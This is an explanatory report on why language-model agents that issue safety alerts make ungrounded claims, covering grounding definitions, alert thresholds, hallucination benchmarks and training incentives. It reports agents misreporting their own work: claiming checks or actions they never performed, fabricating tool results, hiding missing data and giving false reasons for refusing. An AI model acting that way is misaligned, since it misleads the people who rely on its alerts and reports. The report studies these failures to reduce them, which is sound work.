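# Ungrounded output in language-model agents that issue safety alerts, and what prompting, verification and constrained decoding can guarantee

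## How an alerting agent works and the two ways it can be wrong

An alerting agent uses a large language model to read data about the world and decide or state whether people are in danger. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets the data by calling other programs, known as tools, which might query a gas sensor, fetch official weather warnings or monitor a computer network. An alert is ungrounded when it contains a claim that the data do not support. Such a claim can lead people to leave a safe building or stay in a dangerous one.

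Agents of this kind already work in weather guidance, computer security and medicine. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed Stormwise, an open-source assistant, against real warnings. Stormwise turns a place name into coordinates and fetches the current conditions and any active alerts from the US National Weather Service. One of Anthropic's Claude models then returns a main concern, a severity and a list of steps to take.

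In security, agents triage intrusion alarms, sorting real break-ins from harmless events. Google's agent searches the customer's logs, looks up files and addresses in a threat database, and reconstructs which processes on a machine started which others. It then gives a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written explanation, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. Google said in June 2026 that the agent had handled more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

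The medical case is Sentinel, an agent that Kim, Kung and colleagues built for patients who take their own readings at home (*From Days to Minutes*, 2026). When a reading arrives from a blood-pressure cuff, an oximeter or a scale, Sentinel uses 21 tools to consult the patient's record and assigns one of four levels, from "emergency" (staff contact the patient within an hour) to "not an issue".

Some officials use a chatbot without a data feed. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager who asked a chatbot for a graphic of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring to the Alabama coast, and published it with the meteorology wrong. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but the experts Bittle consulted think its use is probably widespread anyway.

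### From sensor to message

In a hypothetical case, a boiler room has two carbon monoxide sensors. Sensor A reads 180 parts per million (ppm) and sensor B reads 4 ppm. The site's rule is to alert at 50 ppm, which is also the average workplace exposure that US regulations allow, according to the federal data sheet *Carbon monoxide*. The agent's query about whether the ventilation is running has timed out. A note stored from an earlier session records that sensor A gave a false alarm last week. The agent must fill in four fields: level, hazard, evidence and action.

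The two readings indicate very different levels of danger. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* says that disorientation, unconsciousness and death are possible at sustained levels above 150 to 200 ppm. At 4 ppm, most people would notice no effects.

Ordinary software, perhaps on a timer, starts the process by sending the model a block of text. The context is all the text the model can draw on for one output, including the output itself as it grows. It opens with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. In the boiler room example, the system prompt contains the 50 ppm rule and the list of fields, and the software also copies the stored note about sensor A into the context. Stormwise's system prompt includes an instruction that, if no alerts are active, the model should state that briefly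 and not make up urgency.

The model accesses the hardware only through outside code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request and the code carries it out. For sensor A, the request names a tool and an argument. The site's program extracts both, queries the sensor and adds "180 ppm" to the context as a tool result. The model then receives the enlarged context and emits either another request or its answer. The number of rounds depends on the case. Sentinel averaged 10.1 tool calls per reading, with 14.2 for those it classed as emergencies and 8.7 for those it classed as no issue.

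The failed ventilation query also comes back as text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to return an informative error message and set a flag that marks the result as an error. But the flag is optional, and the format also accepts an empty result, so the context contains a sign of the timeout only if the site's code puts one there.

At this point the context contains a rule, two numbers, an error and a note, but not the concentration of gas in the room. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) captures this gap by modelling an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions made from observations when the true state of the world is hidden. In each round the agent plans, acts, receives an observation, stores it in memory and updates its estimate of the state. Errors can enter at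 any stage and carry over into the next, so a wrong final message may have begun several steps earlier, in a badly chosen query or a misleading note.

The model generates its answer in tokens, the small units of text it processes. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters on average, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one based on those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the order of the fields matters. If "level" comes first, the model generates the evidence after choosing a level, and the evidence may turn out to be a justification of that level.

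Because of sampling, the same data can also produce different alerts. Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings at a temperature of 1.0. All five runs gave the same severity for 83 readings. They disagreed on the other 17, perhaps partly because each run chose its own tool calls. Stormwise uses a temperature of 0, which reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still give different outputs at that setting.

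Most alerting agents produce a structured final output because a program has to process it. A schema lists the fields and the values each may take. In the boiler room, the "level" field might allow only "none", "caution" and "evacuate". Some designs also let the agent avoid deciding. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026), for example, uses a value that passes the case to a human analyst. The site's software reads the level and delivers the message. "Evacuate" sets off a siren and sends a text to everyone on shift, while "none" adds a line to a log. None of these steps checks whether the finished message matches the condition of the air in the boiler room.

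### Misses and false alarms

An alerting agent can make two kinds of error. It can miss a hazard, by sending no alert or too weak an alert, or raise a false alarm when there is no hazard. Clinicians call these errors undertriage and overtriage. The worst kind of miss is false reassurance, where the agent says conditions are calm while a hazard or an official warning is active, because this may stop someone from checking for danger when they otherwise would have.

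Reducing one error usually increases the other. Home carbon monoxide alarms show this trade-off without a language model. Alarms certified to the US standard sound when the level stays above 70 ppm for an hour or above 150 ppm for ten minutes, according to UL Standards & Engagement. The wait keeps them from sounding each time someone lights a gas stove, but it also delays the warning of a real leak by a few minutes.

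Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Someone who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that it is real, which depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, meaning how common the hazard is.

Suppose a check of the boiler room finds a real leak once in 1,000 times, and the sensor has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Over 100,000 checks the results would be:

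| | Sensor positive | Sensor negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| No leak | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,097 positive readings, 98 come from leaks, which is about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

P(leak | positive) = (0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.089

The sensor is good, but most of its alarms are false because harmless checks outnumber leaks by 999 to 1. Even if only 1% of harmless checks trigger an alarm, false alarms far outnumber real ones. A negative reading is very informative, since only 2 in 98,903 miss a leak.

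People tend to misjudge how a hazard's rarity affects the share of alarms that are correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how much this matters for computer security. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering its sensitivity to 70% would reduce that share to 58%, whereas raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 while still catching every intrusion would reduce it to about 2%. When hazards are rare, the share of correct alarms therefore depends mainly on the false-positive rate.

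Security analysts now face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and still only a negligible fraction are confirmed as compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

Where hazards are common, the same arithmetic gives a much higher share of correct alarms. Sentinel flagged 92 of the 104 readings that a majority of clinicians considered emergency or urgent, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It also flagged 52 of the 363 others, a false-positive rate of 14%, which is far worse than the boiler-room sensor's 1%. Yet 92 of its 144 flags, or 64%, were right, because more than a fifth of the readings needed action. A performance figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how reliable an agent's alarms will be in another. Small samples add further uncertainty. Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about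 80% to 99%.

### When to alert

When a positive reading means a leak only 9% of the time, whether the agent should issue an alert depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed leak. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule, and the simplest form of the derivation takes three lines.

Let p be the probability of a hazard given all the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alert costs something only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence costs something only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × M. Alerting is cheaper when

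(1 − p) × F < p × M

and rearranging for p gives

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Only the ratio matters, so a site does not have to express either harm in money. An evacuation is disruptive even when the leak is real, and Elkan's full formula accounts for this by using how much worse each error is than the correct decision in the same situation. With the numbers here, that moves the threshold only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000.

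In the boiler room, a positive reading raises p from 0.1% to about 9%, about ninety times the threshold. A negative reading lowers it to about 0.002%, about a fiftieth of the threshold. After a single positive reading, the alert is worth sending as long as a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the factor of 1,000 does not need to be exact.

If sensor B is as good as A, samples the same air and errs independently, its low reading cuts p to about 0.2%. That is still twice the threshold, but close enough that the decision now depends heavily on the exact cost ratio.

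F is harder to estimate because false alarms may weaken the response to the next alarm. With one check an hour, the sensor would give a false alarm about every four days and catch a real leak about every six weeks. Drawing on studies of power stations and other plants, Axelsson expected most operators to have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. For public warnings, however, Fadurudeen cites researchers who surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. If staff at a site do start to ignore the siren, the site should include that effect in F, which will raise its threshold.

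The rule also requires a value for p, but many agents go straight from context to alert level without producing one. Elkan points out that standard classifiers, built to be right as often as possible, in effect use a threshold of 50%. A language model does much the same when it decides on the most likely explanation for what is happening in the boiler room and picks a level to match. The most likely explanation may well be that sensor A is faulty again, but it would be wrong to choose "none" on that basis.

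The decision to alert and the description of the hazard should therefore be judged by different standards. After a single positive reading, evacuation would always be justified, even though the statement "There is a leak" would be false about ten times in eleven. The agent can set the level to "evacuate" and still limit the evidence field to what its context supports: sensor A at 180 ppm, sensor B at 4 ppm, ventilation status unknown. The CPSC makes the same distinction in advising households to go outside and call the emergency services when a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, without first trying to find the source.

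## What counts as an ungrounded alert

A claim in an alert is grounded if evidence in the agent's context supports it, whether or not the claim is true. Anyone with a copy of the context can check whether a claim is grounded, but checking whether it is true may require an engineer to take a gas reading in the boiler room.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this relation into a test. A sentence s passes against source material P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to P, s". Simple inference is allowed. In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. A sentence giving his age at the release passes because the listener only has to subtract. Likewise, "Sensor A is above the site's limit" passes in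 the boiler room example because the context contains both the 180 ppm reading and the 50 ppm limit.

The test also specifies when the listener interprets the sentence, so a reading from last week can support a claim about last week but not one about now. P can be any part of the available material, which is risky for alerts. An agent that used only sensor B's reading of 4 ppm could pass the test by saying "Carbon monoxide is low" without mentioning sensor A. For an alert, P should be the whole context, including any evidence against the claim.

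Truth and grounding can combine in four ways. Suppose gas is filling the boiler room, sensor B is stuck at 4 ppm and the fan is running. The agent has none of this information because its ventilation query timed out.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Sensor A reads 180 ppm" | "The air at sensor B contains 4 ppm" |
| Ungrounded | "Ventilation is running normally" | "Sensor B confirms there is no danger" |

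"The air at sensor B contains 4 ppm" is false because the sensor is broken, but it is grounded because sensor B's reading is the only direct evidence about that spot. A better sensor might fix the error, but a better language model would not. The more cautious "Sensor B reads 4 ppm" would be both grounded and true, since it describes only the reading. The ventilation sentence is true by luck, since the agent could have produced it just as easily with the fan stopped.

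Tests also show that correctness and grounding don't always occur together. *Loyal Agents* (2026) classifies 100 sampled replies from a small model, Marin-8B-Instruct, and reports that 70 combined the right action with reasoning that traced back to the permitted evidence. Another 19 took the wrong action although their reasoning was faithful to the evidence, and 8 took the right action on weak grounds.

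### Hallucination against the source and against the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word "hallucination" came to cover both unsupported and false statements. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In summarization, it came to include any detail that the document did not support, even a correct one. Summarization researchers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. Once models were answering questions without a document, the word increasingly meant a fluent but false statement about the world.

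The same output can pass under one meaning and fail under the other. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the world.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for sources that conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one false claim. Checking the claim "There is a leak" requires someone to inspect the boiler if the reference world is the room. If the reference world is the model's context, the answer depends on which sensor takes precedence, and the site has no rule for that.

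"Ventilation is running normally" falls outside this definition if the fan happens to be on but the context doesn't show it. The claim is then true but unknown from the context, and the proposal does not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. That caution makes sense when scoring a benchmark, but the reader of an alert cannot tell a checked statement from a guess. A flat assertion about something the context leaves open should therefore count as ungrounded, as it would count as an extrinsic hallucination in a summary.

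### Seven outputs from the boiler room

Suppose that the stored note also gives sensor A's reading from last week, 95 ppm. The test then gives these verdicts:

| Output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sensor A reads 180 ppm" | Grounded | The tool returned this value |
| "There is a leak" | Ungrounded | The readings make a leak more likely but do not establish one |
| "Ventilation is running normally" | Ungrounded | The query returned no status |
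| "Sensor B confirms there is no danger" | Ungrounded | One low reading cannot rule out danger, and sensor A points the other way |
| "The flue may be blocked" | Borderline | It is a marked guess |
| "Sensor A reads 95 ppm" | Ungrounded | The value is a week old |
| Silence | No verdict | There is no claim to test |

The 95 ppm sentence is a context mismatch, a statement that fits another time, place or case. It is easy to overlook because the number is real. A program that only checked whether each number in the alert appeared somewhere in the context would not flag it. Adding "last week" would make the sentence grounded.

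An agent may also falsely claim to have made a check. "I checked the ventilation and found no fault" is false even if the fan is working, because the query never returned a status. The log of tool calls is enough to settle such claims, without any information about the air itself.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) looked for runs in which agents reported tool results although no tool had run. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, both older models. The surrounding software contributed to this. No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' runs. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without carrying out the request.

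A message can give false reassurance without making any ungrounded claim, because false reassurance depends on the hazard and on what the message leads people to believe. "Sensor B reads 4 ppm, well below the limit" is grounded, but it is false reassurance if it is sent on its own while gas fills the room. Fadurudeen tested for this failure in weather guidance. Conversely, "Sensor B confirms there is no danger" is ungrounded even when the room is safe.

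Speculation is harder to judge. Liu, Gangal and colleagues distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true", and their definition excludes the hedged claim unless it is specific enough to falsify, such as "X is 70% likely". But exempting every hedged sentence would be too lenient, because an agent can add "may" to any claim. "Sensor A may be faulty again" has some support in the stored note, and it could persuade someone to stay in the room.

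A reasonable standard requires the context to contain some evidence for the possibility, and the alert to present it as a guess, outside the evidence field. "The flue may be blocked" arguably meets this standard, since a blocked flue can cause carbon monoxide to build up near a boiler. But that link comes from general knowledge, and Rashkin and colleagues note that sentences which rely on background knowledge are hard to assess because people differ in what they know.

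Models may rarely mark their guesses. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models tool results that could not answer the question. They labelled a response as hedged if it gave a value and warned that the value might be unreliable, and found one such response among 5,111. The other labels were honest reports of the failure, fabrications, and refusals that gave a false reason. An agent that said "I am not permitted to read the ventilation status" after a timeout would be refusing for a false reason. Its explanation would be ungrounded even though it reported no status.

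A test of individual claims cannot catch a missing alert. An agent that stays silent at 180 ppm makes no false or unsupported claim, but it violates the site's rule, and staff who know it is monitoring the room will probably assume the room is safe. An explicit level of "none" is easier to judge because it amounts to a claim that no alert is due, which the reading and the rule contradict.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts some omissions as hallucinations, including cases where an agent calls the right tool and then leaves out part of the result. Every short message leaves something out, so the test has to be whether the missing fact would change what the recipient should do, as Sensor A's reading clearly would.

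### How researchers classify agent hallucinations

The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts hallucinations by the stage at which they arise, and identifies eighteen causes. Its five types are:

- **Reasoning:** the agent makes a plausible plan that is illogical or unsupported.
- **Execution:** it claims to have completed a step that it did not complete.
- **Perception:** its observation differs from the real environment.
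- **Memorization:** it relies on outdated, invented or confused memories.
- **Communication:** agents working together pass on inaccurate information.

This helps a developer find the part that needs repair, but it does not separate ungrounded claims from false ones. The survey lists sensor malfunction as a cause of perception hallucinations, so an agent that faithfully reported a broken sensor's reading could still count as hallucinating.

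*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies an action according to whether it conflicts with the task instructions, the history of earlier steps or the current observations. Issuing no alert at 180 ppm would conflict with the instructions. The paper distinguishes hallucinations from mistakes due to poor planning or missing expertise, which can occur even when an agent has read its context correctly.

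### Measuring hallucinations with MIRAGE-Bench

Agent hallucinations are hard to reproduce because two runs of the same task soon diverge. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested models on single steps saved from earlier runs. They ran agents in six simulated environments, including websites, an office and software repositories, and looked for steps where a known type of problem arose. They kept a step only if the context contained enough evidence for a faithful decision, then saved everything the agent had received. Each model under test gets this same input and produces one next action. The researchers also used OpenAI's o4-mini to create further cases by editing the saved observations.

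In the run that inspired one group of cases, an agent asked a simulated chief technology officer to approve taking some repositories offline for an inspection. When she asked how long it would last, the agent said one to two weeks, although nothing in the context gave a duration.

o4-mini also judges each action. It reads the context and the agent's stated reasoning, and gives 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination. In the office case, the agent would earn 2 points for admitting ignorance and asking for the missing information.

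The hallucination rate is the share of cases that score 0. Among models with complete results, it ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. Impossible goals were the hardest setting, with rates of 41% to 65%, while distracting pop-ups caused hallucinations in at most 15% of cases. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers chose moments likely to cause trouble, so the rates do not measure how often a current alerting agent hallucinates in ordinary use.

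The results also depend on which model is the judge. The scores from o4-mini matched those of human annotators on 75.6% of 160 samples, and it detected 78.9% of the hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 89.5%, with a similar overall accuracy of 76.9%. When the researchers reran o4-mini at a temperature of 1, its scores matched the earlier ones 85% of the time in one run and 82% in another. With errors of this size, a gap of two or three percentage points between models is little evidence of a real difference.

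Agreement with people is an imperfect check. Gurram built a validator that compares an agent's answer with the exact output of simulated tools, without using a language model. Its verdict differed from that of the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The tool data supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. The annotators had agreed closely with one another, but they had seen only task descriptions, not the correct tool results.

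Benchmarks published in 2026 differ in what they count as a hallucination. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 agent runs and counts a run as hallucinated if its final answer is plausible but wrong. A lucky guess therefore passes, and a faithful report of a broken sensor's reading can fail. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step responsible for the error in 41.1% of cases. *HalluWorld* (2026) takes its labels from the state of a simulated world, so no judge has to decide what is true, but the labels measure whether a claim is true rather than whether the agent's evidence supports it.

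Qiu and colleagues inserted errors into records of real agent runs and asked fourteen models whether each record contained a hallucination. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate in Chinese, at 64.6%. The test was balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, but none did so in more than 2.2% of the agent cases in either language.

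## Why a language model fills in what it was not told

After the ventilation query times out, nothing in the agent's context supports the sentence "Ventilation is running normally". A language model may produce it anyway, partly because of how it was trained. Developers first train a model to produce text that resembles existing text, then refine and select it using tests that often give no credit for "I don't know". The agent is also asked for a complete report, which encourages it to fill the gap.

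### Plausible text and unknown facts

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust a model to assign high probability to the passages in a huge collection of text. They minimise the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to passage x. This quantity has no separate term for whether a new sentence is true. Written reports on boiler rooms presumably give the state of the ventilation far more often than they list it as unknown, so the model is more likely to write a status than to write that the status is unknown.

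Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training text is true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn the format of a birthday from many examples, but no pattern connects a person's name to the date.

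Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of classifying them as valid or false. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. A test draws half its statements from real text and half at random from E. The model serves as a classifier if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Then

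share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 arises because the test draws from E only half the time, so a false statement above the threshold adds at least 1/|E| to the model's false output but only 1/(2|E|) to the classification error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to shrink δ because, if there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would bring the model closer to the training text.

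For facts without a pattern, the lower bound on the share of false output is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

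*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the exact bound, which subtracts correction terms. With perfect calibration, the 20% becomes about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million. Country capitals appear so often that the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theory fits academic references less well, because most appear several times, yet models often invent them. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

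### What the inevitability theorems assume

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of these results for a calibrated model and error-free training data, and the later papers extend it to prompts and to models that may abstain. All of these theorems depend on calibration, so they do not prove that hallucination is unavoidable for every model. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats passages from error-free training text. Both escape the bound because they imitate the full range of human writing poorly. Later training can also reduce false statements while making the model less calibrated.

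Kalai and colleagues (2025) summarise another group of theorems, which show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. An alerting agent needs little of that range. If it can emit only a dozen fixed sentences, this trade-off no longer forces it to produce invalid ones.

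Some errors are also inevitable for a trivial reason. As Kalai and Vempala note, a model that gives every string some positive probability will occasionally produce a false one. Sampling alone therefore cannot guarantee zero errors, though the error rate could be tiny.

A forced choice is more serious for an agent. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the error rate for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, without assuming anything about calibration. They illustrate it with an old type of model that predicted each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" in the same way for both. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

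The failed ventilation query creates the same problem. Suppose the fan is on half the time, the timeout looks the same either way, and the form accepts only "running" or "stopped". If the model writes "running" with probability q, its chance of error is

½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q = ½,

whatever the value of q. No amount of training can improve on this without new evidence. If the form also accepts "unknown", the error can fall to zero. Abstaining has its own cost, of course: an agent that answers "unknown" to everything makes no ungrounded claims and warns nobody.

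### Why guessing beats abstaining

Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and can greatly reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why guessing survives this stage with an argument that has three premises:

1. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the scores shape how models behave.
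2. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. A guess has some chance of being correct.

If a guess scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

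A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). For a guess that is 60% likely to be right, the results are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of the 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The threshold for stating a factual claim has the same form as the threshold for sending an alert, but it should be high, while the threshold for ordering an evacuation should be low.

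Partial credit for expressing uncertainty may not be enough to discourage guessing. Qiu and colleagues gave half a point for "uncertain" on a yes-or-no question, but the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time, so choosing "uncertain" could never raise a model's expected score.

The evidence for the second premise is a review of ten prominent benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. Some benchmarks also use language models as graders. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), such graders favour long answers and can mark fluent errors as correct.

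A model can have a higher accuracy score than another and still give far more wrong answers if it rarely declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2%. When the instructions stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided a wrong answer.

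### Objections to the incentive argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a missing fact and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The GPT-5-mini result shows that a stated scoring rule can change how often a model with fixed knowledge abstains, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores caused other models' tendency to guess.

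The incentive to guess is also weaker for some tasks. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), guessing always helps a model's score on multiple-choice tests, but on open questions it helps only if the model has some signal about the answer. A blind guess at a sensor reading would almost never earn a point. The paper does connect the argument to agents, through a result by Yin that links reinforcement learning on school maths problems to hallucinated tool use. That training gave no reward for a response without the right number.

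The second premise is becoming less true. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, and the benchmark now counts towards a widely followed index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, its accuracy score made up 10% of the index and its non-hallucination rate 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown. A model can therefore raise its index score by abstaining instead of guessing wrong, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

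Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty in the prompt is therefore not enough, because these models overestimated how often they were right.

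Access to data doesn't remove the incentive either. If a search or sensor query returns nothing useful, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

### Signals of knowing inside the model

A model's internal activity contains information about whether it can answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default, and a familiar name activated other features that suppressed them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Artificially activating the features for a known name caused the model to make up a sport for Batkin.

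The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Boiler rooms and ventilation are also familiar subjects, so a similar failure might make the model more likely to give an answer about the fan. This is speculative, because the experiment concerned facts learned in training, not missing tool results.

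Comparing a model's answers with each other gives a cruder signal. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had each of the four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, which would lower its score on an accuracy benchmark.

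A model's output may not show when the model is unsure. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### Requests to complete and missing tools

Agents face a pressure that a quiz does not reproduce, because the user wants a task done and the missing fact is only one step in it. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools for functions such as navigation, climate control and weather, and must follow 19 policies. A second language model plays the driver.

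The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 50 with ambiguous requests and 90 "hallucination" tasks. Each hallucination task is a task that could be completed until something it needed was removed: a tool, a tool parameter or part of a tool's result. The agent passes only if it acknowledges the limitation, breaks no policy and makes no invalid tool call. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, passed all three times | Hallucination tasks, average single run | Hallucination tasks, passed all three times |
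|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 39% | 31% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at ordinary tasks but trailed GPT-5 by 15 percentage points in single runs of the hallucination tasks. Evidently, an agent that is good at completing requests won't necessarily admit when it can't complete one.

Kirmayr and colleagues describe a "completion-compliance tension", in which models put satisfying the request ahead of following the rules. They examined failures on tasks where a model's results varied or were mostly poor. In the hallucination tasks, about 40% of GPT-4.1's failures involved active fabrication, such as reporting an action it had not taken. GPT-5 more often hid that something was missing, which accounted for about 70% of its failures.

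Promptfoo's *Agent Missing-Tool Hallucination* repeats an example of each from the paper. One policy requires the sunshade to be open whenever the sunroof is. With the sunshade tool removed, an agent opened the sunroof and told the driver that it had opened both. Another policy requires the agent to close any window more than 20% open before it turns on the air conditioning. The position of one rear window was missing, and the agent turned on the air conditioning without mentioning that it could not check that window. The second case is closer to the boiler room, where an agent could give a level without mentioning that the ventilation query had failed.

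The researchers attribute this pattern to training that rewards plausible completion, perhaps reinforced by human raters who don't notice omissions. Their benchmark measures the behaviour but doesn't test that explanation. It also relies on the simulated driver to judge whether the agent admitted its limits. The researchers ran GPT-5 on the hallucination tasks 450 times, checked the failed runs by hand, and found 22 errors by the simulated driver, so the true pass rates may be somewhat higher.

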